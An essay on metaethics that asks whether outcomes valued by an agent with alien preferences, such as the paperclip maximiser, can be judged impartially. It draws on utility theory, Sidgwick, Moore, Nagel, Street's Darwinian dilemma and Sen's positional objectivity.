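# Whether utility functions can be judged impartially when the agent values the outcome

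## What is being judged, and by what standard

Whether anyone can judge a utility function impartially is a question in ethics and in metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and what, if anything, makes them true. A utility function is a numerical ranking of outcomes that represents an agent's preferences. Suppose an agent with unusual preferences brings about a world that it ranks near the top but that others find worthless or terrible. They will want to call that world bad, and perhaps the agent's utility function too. Can they mean anything more than that the world is bad by their own standards?

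The usual example is the paperclip maximiser, an imagined agent whose only final goal is that there be more paperclips. LessWrong's *Paperclip maximizers* (2022) points out that paperclips suit the purpose because they carry little emotional load, unlike curing cancer or winning wars. In *Is a paperclipper better than nothing?*, DataPacRat, a user of the same online forum, reduced the problem to a single choice. Either all life and sapience in the solar system, and presumably in the universe, dies except for a sapient paperclip-making AI, or the AI dies as well. Anyone who would keep the AI then faces further choices: the AI or a single bacterium, the AI or a self-sustaining population of trilobites, the AI or a population of australopithecines, and so on until they value both options equally.

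Some commenters preferred the maximiser to nothing. One would keep it as a memorial, since paperclips are a human invention. Another counted as triumphs the difficult problems in physics and logistics that it would have to solve. Arun, in *Let's make paperclips!*, similarly suspects that a world committed to paperclips would be "surprisingly rich", since it would need better ways to process raw materials and missions between planets. A more guarded commenter gave some weight to several theories of welfare and noted that the maximiser could do passably on a number of them, because it has desires it can satisfy and can learn and grow. They concluded that, leaving aside what it does to other life, its existence is better than nothing but far short of the best use of the same resources.

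Others preferred a universe without sapience. One argued that a maximiser that has converted everything within reach might still want to convert parts of a multiverse it cannot reach, and that its existence could be bad on balance if unsatisfied desires count as bad. Another was unsure but thought they might miss the beautiful rock formations, even with nobody left to look at them. Some commenters were indifferent. One of them expected the maximiser to have no feelings, and another would flip a coin because they would not be around to see either result. In DataPacRat's summary, people had called the maximiser better than a universe without sapience, worse than it, and about the same. Nobody counted how many people held each view, and a forum thread would not be a reliable poll.

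Much of this disagreement is about consequences. One commenter gave three answers to three versions of the question. If life could arise again naturally, they chose nothing over the maximiser, because the maximiser would probably prevent it. If life could never again arise naturally, they chose the maximiser, which might make a mistake and produce something worthwhile. If life could not return by any route, they chose nothing again, because the universe contains things that would be less "cool" as paperclips. Only the last answer is about what a universe of paperclips is worth in itself, and DataPacRat immediately asked whether coolness matters when no one is left to judge it.

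In one exchange, a commenter called the maximiser's life not worth living, and about as repugnant as the life of a cow that wants to be eaten. Another asked whether they meant that the maximiser was wrong to judge its life worth living, or only that if they were the maximiser, their life would fail their current standards. The first commenter replied, "By my standards, sure," explaining that they saw no sense in objective morality and so had no other standards to use. They gave the maximiser's own opinion some weight, but not much.

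### What the numbers mean

A utility function u describes the preferences of an agent that can consistently compare any two outcomes and any two gambles between outcomes. It gives each outcome a number so that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility, which is the average of the numbers weighted by the outcomes' probabilities. The numbers do not measure pleasure, so an agent that feels nothing can have a utility function.

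Many sets of numbers describe the same preferences. Multiply every utility by some a above 0, add any b, and call the result v, so that v = a·u + b. If a gamble yields outcome x₁ with probability p₁, x₂ with probability p₂ and so on, then

p₁v(x₁) + p₂v(x₂) + … = a·[p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …] + b,

because the probabilities add up to 1. Whichever gamble came out ahead under u therefore comes out ahead under v. (A negative a would turn the ranking upside down.) Celsius and Fahrenheit stand in the same relation: they differ in where zero lies and in how big a degree is, and agree about which of two days was warmer.

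Ordinalists hold that even this is too much structure, and that only the order of the outcomes is meaningful. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* contains a reply that doesn't use gambles. Suppose someone looking for a flat cares about size, location and cost, and their ranking of two flats never depends on the features the flats share. Gérard Debreu proved in 1960 that, for complete and transitive preferences over three or more such features, a flat's utility can be a sum of separate scores for its features if and only if this condition holds. If the features are also fine-grained enough, and small changes in them make only small differences, any two scorings of this kind differ at most in their unit and their zero.

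Either way the zero is arbitrary, and "this outcome has positive utility" means nothing until someone chooses one. Here the zero is a universe empty of life, minds and paperclips. A positive number then means that the agent prefers the outcome to emptiness, and a negative number means that it would rather have emptiness. Four futures will serve as a running example, with utilities for a maximiser and for one human:

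| Future | What it contains | Maximiser's utility | Human's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | All paperclips | 1 | 0 |
| B | A human settlement with a few paperclip factories | 0.05 | 1 |
| C | A human settlement only | 0 | 1 |
| D | An empty universe | 0 | 0 |

The 0.05 means that the maximiser is indifferent between B for certain and a gamble with a 5% chance of A and a 95% chance of D. If we multiply the maximiser's column by 200 and subtract 50, A becomes 150, B becomes −40, and C and D become −50. B is now negative, but the maximiser's preferences have not changed. The gamble is worth 0.05 × 150 + 0.95 × (−50) = −40, the same as B. Rescaling also preserves the ratios of differences, so the difference between D and A is always twenty times the difference between D and B. Each column has its own unit, so nothing so far relates the maximiser's 1 to the human's 1.

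The human in the table agrees with the commenters who rated the maximiser about the same as nothing. Someone who would mourn the rock formations would give A a negative number, and someone who wanted a memorial would give it a small positive one.

Ordinary uses of "good" may need a zero too. Linguists commonly analyse "tall" as "taller than some standard that the context supplies", and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* (2008) it would be peculiar if "good" worked very differently. Many moral philosophers have replied that a complete list of what is better than what would still leave out what is good. We should expect this if context supplies the standard, because the list does not include the standard. A person who calls A bad may mean that it is worse than C or that it is worse than nothing, and the human's column supports only the first claim.

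### Three senses of "good"

"Have utility to whom?" asked one participant in DataPacRat's thread. The answer changes with the sense of "good".

An outcome is good according to an agent if that agent's utility function ranks it highly, so A is good according to the maximiser by definition. The maximiser needs no opinion about goodness for this to be true. It could have no beliefs about value, or it could agree with the human that A is worthless and rank it first anyway. Asking whether the maximiser is "wrong in its judgement" therefore assumes that it has made a judgement, which a preference need not involve.

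An outcome is good for an agent if it makes that agent's own life go better. Suppose that the last step towards A is for the maximiser to take itself apart for wire, a possibility one commenter raised in passing. The maximiser still ranks A highest, but it is much less clear that being taken apart is good for it. Similarly, a parent may rank highest an outcome in which the parent loses everything. Fletcher, in *The Locative Analysis of Good For Formulated and Defended*, distinguishes three things that "good from X's perspective" might mean: what X believes to be good, what X has reason to favour, and what contributes to X's well-being. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy more loosely treats "agent-relative goods" and things that are good for someone in particular as the same class, which makes it easy to mistake what the maximiser wants for what would benefit it.

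Whether A is good for a maximiser depends on the theory of welfare. If a life goes well to the extent that its owner gets what it wants, A is probably good for a maximiser that survives to see it. If welfare consists in pleasant experience, A is good for the maximiser only if it feels something. One participant compared refusing to count the maximiser's enjoyment with refusing to buy friends any ice cream except one's own favourite flavour. The critic replied that a friend might ask for cocaine. Both comparisons concern what is good for the agent, not whether the universe is better for containing it.

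An outcome is impartially good if it is good without qualification, not merely good for someone or according to someone. Philosophers call this "good simpliciter", and some doubt that there is any such thing. Philippa Foot argued that when people seem to talk about it, they mean what is good for someone they leave unmentioned. Richard Kraut and Christine Korsgaard hold that nothing can be good without being good for someone. J. L. Mackie granted that people use "good" in an unqualified sense but concluded that they are mistaken when they do. G. E. Moore, by contrast, took unqualified goodness as basic and struggled to make sense of "good for". Another proposal treats goodness for Jack as goodness from Jack's point of view, and unqualified goodness as goodness from the point of view of the universe. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on value, however, it is hard to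 see what a point of view could be if Jack and the universe each have one. The dispute is still open. Abma's *Good-For and Good-Simpliciter* surveys the attempts to settle it and finds that many try to show that one of the two concepts is defective.

If Foot is right, "A is bad" is incomplete until the speaker says whom A is bad for. In a universe that contains only paperclips, there may be no one for A to be bad for.

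### What "impartial" could demand

Bernard Gert defined an agent as impartial towards a group, in some respect, if the agent's actions in that respect are not influenced by which members of the group gain or lose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) gives the example of someone who picks an accountant purely on friends' recommendations. They are impartial as to the accountants' gender and age, even though they may be thinking only of their own money. So anyone who asks for an impartial verdict on the four futures has to specify what it should be impartial about. People who ask for one usually want at least one of three things.

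People who ask for an impartial judgment may want everyone who judges the outcome to reach the same verdict. David Hume observed that a man who calls another his enemy speaks for himself, but a man who calls another depraved expects his whole audience to agree.

People who ask for an impartial judgment may want equal weight for every being affected. Henry Sidgwick thought it self-evident that one individual's good matters no more than another's "from the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe".

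Or they may want a verdict that does not depend on anything about the evaluator that could have been otherwise, such as species, upbringing or tastes. Roderick Firth's ideal observer, who knows all the relevant facts and has no emotions and no particular interests, comes close to this. Richard Brandt replied that it is unclear whether a being with no interests would support a moral system at all.

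A judgement can meet one of these demands and fail another. If a population of elitists all agree that the powerful have rights that ordinary people lack, their verdict is the same whoever gives it, but it does not weigh people equally. If the only evaluators left in existence are paperclip maximisers, they all agree that A is best, but only because of who happens to be left, so their agreement still rests on a contingent standpoint.

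Giving everyone's good equal weight does not guarantee agreement either. Suppose the maximiser has desires but no feelings, and two people each resolve to count its good exactly as much as anyone else's. The one who thinks welfare is the satisfaction of desire ranks A above D, while the one who thinks welfare is pleasant experience ranks them equally, though neither has favoured anyone. Their resolve to count everyone equally might also be a product of how their parents raised them, in which case it is contingent too.

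A verdict can be free of contingent standpoints without giving everyone equal weight. Suppose it were a fact, whatever anyone thought or felt, that great achievements matter more than ordinary contentment. A verdict based on that fact would depend on no one's standpoint but would still favour high achievers.

Iris Marion Young denied that anyone can adopt an unsituated point of view, or reason about a moral question without a particular social and historical context. Marilyn Friedman added that even a person who did reach such a viewpoint would have no independent way to confirm it. Amartya Sen proposed a less demanding standard, open impartiality, which consists in giving adequate attention to viewpoints from outside one's own group. He contrasted it with closed impartiality, which is fairness within a fixed group. A panel of humans who rank C above A after scrupulously fair discussion among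 themselves has been impartial only in the closed sense. Sen was writing about human societies, and part of the disagreement is over whether a maximiser's viewpoint is among those that deserve attention.

### The outcome, the utility function and the agent

Someone who says the maximiser is bad may be judging the outcome, the utility function or the agent. Judging the outcome means asking whether A is a good way for the universe to be. Judging the utility function means asking either whether it ranks outcomes correctly, if there is a correct ranking, or what would happen if an agent with enough power acted on it.

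Verdicts on the outcome and on the utility function can differ. The maximiser in B has the same utility function as the one in A but has achieved far less, perhaps because it was too weak or because it struck a bargain, and the human gives B the highest score. A person whose ranking of outcomes nobody would fault could also bring about A by building the wrong machine.

Judging the agent means considering its motives, and the maximiser's motives look better than its effects. Arun notes that it could take the resources humans depend on without hating humanity or consciously seeking power. The commenter who found the two options equal would wish it ill only half-heartedly, to the small extent that they saw it as a person and not "a force of clips", and did not extend the ill will to each paperclip. "Good" can also mean skilled, as Jack may be a good thief. A maximiser can be excellent at making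 paperclips, but if any goal can go with any degree of intelligence, its skill is no evidence that paperclips are worth having.

Much of what follows depends on whether any of these verdicts could be true regardless of what anyone thinks or wants. Moral realism is the view that some evaluative claims are true independently of anyone's attitudes. If "A is worthless" is one of them, it would stay true even if every agent ranked A first. Moral antirealism denies that any evaluative claim is true in this way. An antirealist can still call A worthless, and may take the remark to express an attitude or to be true relative to one.

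Antirealists can give every being equal weight as easily as realists can, and they can hope for agreement if evaluators' attitudes turn out to match. They would find it harder to supply a verdict that doesn't depend on any contingent standpoint, because they would have to find attitudes that every possible agent must have, including the maximiser.

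## The view that some outcomes are good whoever values them

Moral realists think that an agent can be wrong about what is valuable, just as it can be wrong about how far away the Moon is. If they are right, the maximiser's approval of A does not show that A is good. The maximiser could know every relevant fact, reason perfectly and never change its mind, and paperclips could still be worthless. Even if it has no beliefs about value, a realist can still say that its ranking differs from the correct one.

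People deciding what to do often think along realist lines. In *The Limits of Objectivity*, Thomas Nagel (1979) observes that they assume their question has an answer they might fail to find, and do not assume a conclusion is correct because they have reached it. Ordinary speech also fits realism. In *The Evolutionary Debunker Meets Sentimental Realism*, Rossi and Tappolet (2016) point out that "Sarah is admirable" has the same structure as "The ball is round", and that when people disagree about value, at least one of them seems to be mistaken.

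Moore argued from disagreement against the view that "x is good" merely reports the speaker's approval. If it did, one person who called A good and another who called it bad could both be telling the truth, so they would not be contradicting each other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005), C. L. Stevenson later opposed him with a subtler view, that moral judgements express feelings and can conflict without being true or false. Moore conceded that this view had as good a claim to be true as his own, then withdrew the concession and said he could not imagine why he had made it.

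However, antirealists can also allow for error about value, so the possibility of error does not establish realism. Sharon Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, gives the example of a man who thinks he has reason to treat outsiders worse than members of his own group. A constructivist can call him mistaken if he would give up that judgement after testing it against everything else he values. Antirealists can count the attitudes we would have on reflection among those that value depends on, so they disagree with realists about whether a maximiser is mistaken if it would still prefer paperclips after any amount of reflection.

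Realists appeal to intuition. *Two Dogmas of LessWrong*, an essay posted on that forum, argues that torturing infants for fun would be wrong even if everyone approved of it, and that it was bad for a dinosaur to have its throat ripped out even though nobody then had any moral beliefs. Both examples count against the view that things are bad because observers disapprove of them, but not against every kind of antirealism, because the infant and the dinosaur presumably hated what was happening to them. An example that counted against every kind would need a victim who didn't mind what was happening.

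### Everyone's good and everyone's pain

Sidgwick's remark about the point of view of the universe comes near the end of a short derivation. Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, begins with a single life. The mere date of an experience, he thinks, is no reason to care about it more or less, so a moment next year matters as much as a moment today, allowing for uncertainty. We get a person's "good on the whole" by putting together the goods of all the moments. Sidgwick then treats different beings as he has treated different moments. If g(i, t) stands for how good things are for being i at time t, and goods simply add up, universal good is

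G = Σᵢ Σₜ g(i, t),

with no extra weight for any being or any date. Sidgwick needs one more intuition before this has any bearing on conduct, which is that a rational being ought to aim at good generally and not just at its own part of it. He infers that each of us ought to regard another's good as much as our own, except where it is smaller, or harder to know or to bring about. (Moore went further and accused egoists of contradicting themselves.)

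If the paperclip maximiser has a good of its own, that good counts in the sum on the same terms as a human's, but the paperclips do not count because they have no good of their own.

Nagel calls a reason agent-relative if its general form refers to the person who has it. For example, if everyone has reason to want what is in their own interest, then Jones has reason to want something that benefits him and harms Smith, and Smith has reason to want it not to happen. A reason is agent-neutral if its general form doesn't refer to the person who has it, as when anyone has reason to want less wretchedness in the world. Nagel then asks which sort of reason pain provides.

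In *The View from Nowhere*, Nagel (1986) quickly sets aside the idea that pain provides no reasons, since we could not then say that someone has a reason to keep their hand off a hot stove. He takes more seriously the idea that pain is bad only for the person in pain. On that view, he has a reason to take aspirin for his headache, but there is no impersonal reason for him to have one, which he finds very peculiar. The wish to be rid of pain is not a personal project like learning the violin. People in pain want it to stop because it is bad, and they don't first have to decide to want that. If someone asks why the pain of a man groaning in the next bed should matter to anyone else, Nagel replies that "pain is awful", and the man's is as awful as anyone else's. In Nagel's words, "This experience ought not to go on, whoever is having it."

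Carlson (1990), in *Pain and the quantum leap to agent-neutral value*, objects that the conclusion does not follow. Even if everyone's pain is equally awful, Nagel still has to show that this awfulness gives reasons to people who are not feeling it. Carlson is right that a proof would need this step, but Nagel does not claim to have a proof. He says the badness of pain seems self-evident to him, so he has trouble finding anything more certain to support it with. He asks only which hypothesis is the most reasonable, and he accepts that someone could reject his without contradiction. Similarly, he says that the person in Hume's example, who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have a scratched finger, is consistent but objectively wrong.

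If Nagel is right about pain, the maximiser has a reason not to hurt people while pursuing A, whether or not that reason motivates it. His view gives less support to its wish for paperclips. Nagel thinks preferences lack the neutrality of pain, and gives the example of people who want to run twenty-six miles without stopping. He does not call them irrational, but he can understand their reasons only from inside a set of values alien to him. He says an objective view need not affirm such reasons or conflict with them.

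### What a realist needs in order to rank the futures

Sidgwick's sum doesn't specify what to add, and Nagel's argument covers only pain and pleasure. To rank the four futures, a realist also needs a theory of what is good, and realists disagree about that.

Sidgwick concluded that only happiness is good in itself. He asked his readers to consider, in a "cool hour", whether knowledge, beauty or virtue would matter apart from the conscious life that goes with them, and it seemed clear to him that they would not. He also said that common sense commends these ideals roughly in proportion to the happiness they produce, and that people are most impressed by knowledge when it has proved useful. He admitted that "several cultivated persons" disagreed. He suspected that they did so because the word "pleasure" suggested the coarser kinds to them, and because they had noticed that people who pursue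 only their own happiness tend to get less of it.

In his final argument, Sidgwick challenges anyone who counts truth and beauty as goods alongside happiness to say how much truth is worth how much beauty, and how much pain either would justify. He had found no systematic answer that he thought deserved serious consideration.

For a hedonist like Sidgwick, A and D are equally good if nothing in A feels anything. C is better than both if its settlers enjoy their lives on balance, and B is better than C only if the factories make people happier. This ranking is close to the human's column in the table of utilities. But if the maximiser survives in A and enjoys what it sees, A is better than D, and with enough enjoyment it is better than C as well. A hedonist could not reject this result on the grounds that the pleasure is a machine's.

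Moore rejected the restriction to conscious life. Sidgwick had written that no one would think it rational to aim at beauty in nature that no human being could possibly contemplate. "I, for one, do consider this rational", Moore (1903) replied in the *Hedonism* chapter of *Principia Ethica*. He imagined two worlds that no human being could ever see, one with mountains, rivers, sunsets and stars in perfect proportion, and the other "simply one heap of filth". He thought it better that the beautiful world should exist, and that we would have a duty to produce it if we could do nothing better. He granted that it would be better still with people there to enjoy it, and that in practice greater goods nearly always come first.

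The comparison is an early use of what Moore called the method of isolation. To find out whether something is good in itself, we imagine a universe that contains only that thing and ask whether that universe would be good. This excludes any value the thing has only as a means.

Applying the method to A and D gives a result Sidgwick would have rejected. Nothing lives in D, but it still has the mountains and stars that the maximiser in A has turned into paperclips. Someone who shares Moore's judgement about the two worlds has a reason to prefer D, unless they find paperclips more beautiful than mountains. A realist who values achievement for its own sake could prefer A, because making it required enormous feats of engineering. A realist who values knowledge could also prefer A, provided the maximiser counts as knowing things and has not taken itself apart. So people who agree that there is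 a fact about which future is better could still disagree about which one it is.

Sidgwick and Moore each considered whether beauty is good when no one observes it, and they reached opposite conclusions. Their disagreement doesn't show that there is no fact about the matter, just as a dispute about the age of a rock doesn't show that the rock has no age. But geologists have ways of settling such disputes, while neither Sidgwick nor Moore had an independent way to check the other's conclusion.

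Moore had another argument against hedonism, which he took from Plato's *Philebus*. Protarchus says that he would be content with a life of the greatest pleasures and nothing else. Socrates replies that without intelligence, memory or true opinion, Protarchus would not know that he was enjoying himself or remember it afterwards, and would be living the life of an oyster. Moore concluded that anyone who values pleasure must also value consciousness of it, and so cannot hold that pleasure is the only good. Sidgwick can fairly answer that by "pleasure" he meant desirable consciousness or feeling of any kind, which excludes a pleasure that nobody is conscious of. Nagel was unsure whether anything has value independently of all interests and desires, though he was drawn to the idea in aesthetics.

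### Whether anything can be simply good

Some philosophers think that the search for good outcomes rests on a misuse of the word "good". Peter Geach compared it with "big". A grey mouse is grey and is a mouse, but a big flea is only big for a flea. Geach held that "good" always works like this, so that a good thief is good as a thief and nothing is just good. Judith Jarvis Thomson argued that whatever is good is good in some particular way, such as good at chess or good for one's health. Kraut thinks that once we know pain is bad for the person who has it, adding that it is bad, period, explains nothing further.

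A realist could answer Geach better by avoiding the adjective than by calling A a bad outcome. "Bad outcome" does make A bad of a kind, but the meaning of "outcome", unlike that of "thief", gives no standard for judging one. Sidgwick defined the good as what one ought to desire, and Nagel explains agent-neutral value as what anyone has reason to want to happen. "Everyone has reason to want C and not A" may be false, but it isn't incomplete in the way that "it is big" is. The dispute is then about whether such reasons exist, which grammar can't settle.

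Kraut's point still applies after the rewording, though it counts more against Moore than against Nagel. Kraut can agree that we all have reason to want the man in the next bed to get an analgesic, since his pain is bad for him. But nobody lives in Moore's beautiful world, so nothing there is good for anyone. If Kraut is right, we have no reason to prefer that world to the heap of filth, or to prefer D to a version of A with nothing left that could benefit or suffer.

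### Street's Darwinian dilemma

Street raises a different problem. If there are evaluative truths independent of all our attitudes, we need to explain why creatures with our evolutionary history would have come to believe any of them.

Her first premise is that natural selection has greatly influenced what people value. People in many cultures think that they have reason to stay alive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should help those who have helped them. Creatures with the opposite values, who thought that danger was a reason to do something and that kindness called for revenge, would have walked off cliffs, attacked their offspring, and left few descendants.

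Street thinks that selection shaped our moral judgements indirectly. On her account, it acted on more basic tendencies, such as a chimpanzee's feeling that a threat to its young calls for a response, and these tendencies influenced the judgements that people later learned to put into words. If we had evolved more like lions, males might often have felt that they should kill other males' offspring, and our considered morality would have looked different. She calls the evolutionary details speculative, and her argument depends on their being roughly right.

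The realist has to say how this history is related to the evaluative truths. If they are unrelated, relying on our values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides determine the boat's course. The boat might get there, but only by an extraordinary coincidence. There are vastly more possible sets of values than true ones, so most of our evaluative judgements would probably be false.

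A realist may reply that we can correct the influence of natural selection by reflecting on our values. Street agrees that reflection has greatly changed what people value, but argues that we can assess one evaluative judgement only by relying on others. If selection distorted all of them, we are checking distorted judgements against others that are also distorted.

If there is a relation, the natural proposal is that our ancestors survived partly because they could recognise evaluative truths. Street calls this the tracking account and treats it as a scientific hypothesis that competes with her own, the adaptive link account. On her account, valuing their children helped our ancestors to reproduce because it made them look after those children. It would have had the same effect whether or not children were valuable.

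She thinks this explanation is much better. It is simpler, because it does not need evaluative truths. It is also clearer, because we can see how noticing a predator keeps an animal alive, but not how noticing an irreducible truth about value would. And it explains more. People everywhere tend to favour their own group over outsiders, which makes sense if those who did so tended to help relatives and people likely to help them in return. The tracking account would explain this tendency by saying that we really should favour our own group, which many of us no longer believe.

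If the dilemma works, it applies to the human who prefers C to A. Human beings survive in C, and natural selection would have led us to value that whatever the evaluative truth is. The human could not answer this by pointing out that the maximiser got its values from a programmer, because Street thinks any good causal explanation of our values, evolutionary or not, raises the same problem.

### The replies

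Some realists identify goodness with a natural property, much as chemists identify water with H₂O, and animals can evolve to detect natural properties. Street objects that we would still have to find out which property goodness is. These realists say that we should use our best moral theory, but we build that theory from judgements that selection has shaped, so the same dilemma applies to it. They could say instead that our attitudes determine which property the word "good" refers to. A community of paperclip lovers would then use the word for a different property, so they and we would not really be disagreeing, and neither side would be mistaken. Street counts this view as antirealism.

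Other realists suggest that our knowledge of value is a by-product of other abilities, like our knowledge of astrophysics. Selection never favoured our ancestors for understanding stars. Street asks which ability the knowledge of value grew out of. If that ability had nothing to do with value, then a sophisticated ability to detect evaluative truths arose by luck, which she finds about as plausible as a human eye arising as a side effect of something unrelated. If it already involved some grasp of value, the realist has to explain that grasp, again either by luck or by selection for tracking evaluative truths.

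The by-product reply is most persuasive for abstract principles such as Sidgwick's. Selection can explain why parents favour their own children, but it is harder to see how it would produce the belief that a stranger's good matters just as much. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer have argued on these grounds that we owe that belief to reason. Sidgwick did not worry about the origin of his axioms, because no one had shown that their causes tended to make them false. Street's test is stricter, because it counts against a belief if its causes have nothing to do with the truth. Even if reason supports giving everyone's good equal weight, we still need to know what is good for each person, and selection would have favoured many of our views about that anyway.

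David Enoch disputes Street's claim that any relation between selection and the truth must be a tracking relation. Suppose that survival is at least somewhat good. Selection favoured creatures that valued survival, because they were more likely to survive. Their evaluative beliefs were therefore roughly right, even though the truth of those beliefs had no effect on anything. The goodness of survival is a third factor that links what selection favoured to what is true. Rossi and Tappolet, who think that emotions such as admiration are perceptions of value, defend their own third-factor argument.

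Enoch has found a real gap, since two things can match without either having caused the other. In later work Street answered that such explanations beg the question, because they assume that survival is good, which we would believe whether or not it was true. A paperclip maximiser could argue in the same way that paperclips are good, that its builders made it value paperclips, and that its values are therefore reliable. Realists can reply that nobody can show their eyesight to be reliable without trusting some of what they see. But we can at least explain why animals that saw predators did better than animals that did not, and the explanation refers to the predators. Enoch shows that realism is compatible with our evolutionary history, but his argument gives someone who doubts that survival is good no reason to change their mind.

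The remaining reply is that perhaps we know pleasure is good and pain is bad by acquaintance, that is, by having them rather than by inference. Neil Sinhababu has argued that we learn that pleasure is good through introspection, which is a reliable guide to what our experiences are like. Street answers a similar appeal to pain by asking what pain is, but she considers only whether pain gives the sufferer a reason to stop it, which is a weaker claim than Nagel's.

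One possibility is that pain is a sensation that the person feeling it may or may not mind. After certain drugs or operations, some patients report that they feel the same sensation as before but it no longer bothers them. Street imagines a patient with a broken leg who takes a miracle drug and comes to enjoy the sensation. He still has other reasons to let the leg heal, such as being able to walk, but it seems implausible that the sensation itself still gives him one. He is the victim who doesn't mind, and few people will feel the realist's intuition about him. The other possibility is that a sensation counts as pain only if the person feeling it is unreflectively inclined to take it as something to avoid or stop. In that case pain may well be bad, but its badness depends on an evaluative attitude. Street says the same argument works for pleasure.

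A realist has a possible reply. Street herself notes that Hitler would not have been depraved if he had valued peace and human rights, and that realists can accept this. His attitudes are part of what they are judging. A realist could treat a sufferer's dislike the same way and hold that it is bad, whatever anyone thinks, for a creature to have a sensation it hates. But the evaluative truth would then be a general principle about all creatures, which feeling one's own headache does not obviously reveal. Acquaintance with pleasure and pain would also not be enough to rank A against D. We might learn from it that happiness is good, but not that beauty and achievement aren't.

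### What philosophers believe

In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of academic philosophers, run by David Bourget and David Chalmers, about 62% of respondents accepted or leaned towards moral realism and about 26% towards antirealism. In the 2009 survey the figures were about 56% and 28%. *Two Dogmas of LessWrong* treats the realist majority as evidence for realism, because people who have studied a question carefully are more likely to be right about it. It also mentions a small Twitter poll in which 82.6% agreed that torturing infants for fun would be wrong even if nobody thought so.

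These surveys measure opinion. The philosophers' opinion deserves some weight because they know the arguments, but they were answering a question about morality in general. Someone can believe in objective duties and still agree with Geach that no outcome is simply good. If Street's first premise is true, the respondents also share an evolutionary history that would have given them many of the same values whether or not those values were correct. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among observers with unrelated histories would be.

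## The view that goodness is relative to the evaluator

Realists can hold that some rankings of outcomes are correct and others mistaken without claiming that the same ranking is correct for everyone. Nagel's agent-relative reasons differ from person to person. In "Rights and Agency" (1982), Amartya Sen asked whether the goodness of an outcome could vary in the same way. If it can, two people may rank two futures in opposite orders and both be right.

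Regan (1983) describes this view in *Against Evaluator Relativity* before arguing against it. In a consequence-based morality, agents ought to bring about the available outcome that scores highest on some function. The morality is evaluator-neutral if everyone has the same function, V(x), where x is an outcome. It is evaluator-relative if the function also depends on the evaluator i, written V(i, x). V represents how good outcomes are from the agent's position. It is not a utility function, because the agent's preferences can fail to match it.

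In the main example, Jones has a son called Tommy, Smith has a son called John, and each father ought to give special weight to his own son. Suppose that a benefit to one's own son counts three times as much as a benefit to the other boy. If t is Tommy's gain and j is John's, then

V(Jones, x) = 3t + j and V(Smith, x) = t + 3j.

Giving a single unit of benefit to Tommy is worth 3 from Jones's position and 1 from Smith's. On a neutral theory with V(x) = t + j, it makes no difference which boy gets the unit. The fathers can agree about every fact, including how good each outcome is from each position, and still rightly prefer different outcomes.

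### Killing and failing to prevent a killing

Many people think it worse to kill someone than to fail to stop somebody else from doing so. Bernard Williams and others doubted that consequentialists could explain this, since either way one person dies and one person commits a murder. In *Objectivity and Position*, Sen (1992) defends consequence-based ethics by replying that the consequences are the same only if everyone has to evaluate them without regard to their own part in them, which the objectors take for granted. A murder is part of the state of affairs it produces, so Macbeth has reason to view Duncan's death differently from people who took no part in it, and Othello is not free to see Desdemona's death as others can.

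Suppose that a murder counts as −10 from the murderer's position and as −1 from anyone else's. For someone who could prevent two murders only by committing one, killing would count as −10 and refusing as −2, so they ought not to kill. On a neutral function, every murder would count as −1, so killing would have the higher value.

Regan notes that Sen discussed evaluator-relative theories with apparent favour but never recommended one. In a passage quoted in *Individual judgments and social choice in Sen's idea of justice and democracy* (Gilardone and Baujard, 2013), Sen allows evaluators' rankings to differ only so far as their positions differ. We can write this as V(i, x) = W(p(i), x), where p(i) is i's position and W is the same function for everyone. Two evaluators in the same position must then rank outcomes the same way.

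Anyone can also work out how good an outcome is from a position they do not occupy. Smith can ask how bad Tommy's broken leg is from the position of Tommy's father, and he should get the same answer as Jones. Sen called this requirement "authorship invariance" in his 1984 Dewey Lectures. He argued that moral values can be both positional and objective, because value can be relative to position and still meet this requirement.

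### Mount Everest and the hidden coin

Sen compared the goodness of an outcome to the beauty of a mountain. Mount Everest can be beautiful from five miles south and not from five miles east. These two claims do not contradict each other, and both can be objective, because anyone can go to either spot and check.

Sen later developed this into a general account of positional objectivity. An observation is positionally objective if other people in the same position could make it too. "The Moon looks small from here" is positionally objective, although the Moon is not small. A sensible estimate of the odds on a coin toss is too. Suppose Ann tosses a fair coin, looks at it and hides it from Ben. Ben should treat heads and tails as equally likely, even though Ann knows which it is, and so should anyone else in his position.

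If we want to know how the coin landed, however, we should ask Ann. Sen calls a judgement trans-positional if it compares and combines what people observe from several positions. He was partly correcting Nagel, who had described objectivity as a view from nowhere. Sen thought that people have to construct such a view out of what they see from particular positions, and that they may fail or reach more than one answer.

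People can also share a view because of their position and still be wrong. Sen reported that life expectancy in the Indian state of Kerala was more than 70 years, against 57 for India as a whole, yet people in Kerala reported far more illness than people in other states. People in Bihar and Uttar Pradesh reported little illness, though death rates there were very high. Sen argued that this was because education and public health services make people more likely to recognise an illness. Americans reported most of the same illnesses at even higher rates than Keralans, but it would be a mistake to conclude from this that Americans were the least healthy.

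Evaluator relativity therefore does not follow from the fact that fathers generally rank their own sons' interests higher. A defender also has to show that no other viewpoint can correct a father's ranking, which is true of the view of Everest from the south but not of a villager's report of good health.

### Fathers and mountains

A more obvious worry about relative theories is that they seem to violate universalizability, the requirement that like cases be treated alike. Jones ought to help his child, Tommy, but Smith, facing the same choice, ought to help his own child, John. Regan rejects this objection, arguing that both fathers ought to do the same thing if we describe the options as "help your own child" and "help the other child".

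He adds that redescription will not always work. A theory might assign Jones a high value for wilderness, and assign Smith no value for wilderness but a high value for activities that use a lot of energy, even though nothing about either man explains the difference. Such a theory is arbitrary and would not be universalizable. Sen's restriction to positions should exclude it, because the restriction requires some fact about Jones's position to explain his ranking.

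Regan has a stronger case against the comparison with Everest. The mountain looks different from the south and from the east because the eye receives different patterns of light. Suppose Tommy breaks his leg, and Jones calls it terrible while Smith says it's a shame but not as bad as Jones makes out. Nothing in their disagreement corresponds to the different patterns of light. We can also distinguish how the mountain looks from whether that look is beautiful. But how the broken leg "looks" from Jones's moral position is just his moral judgement, so it cannot explain why he judges as he does.

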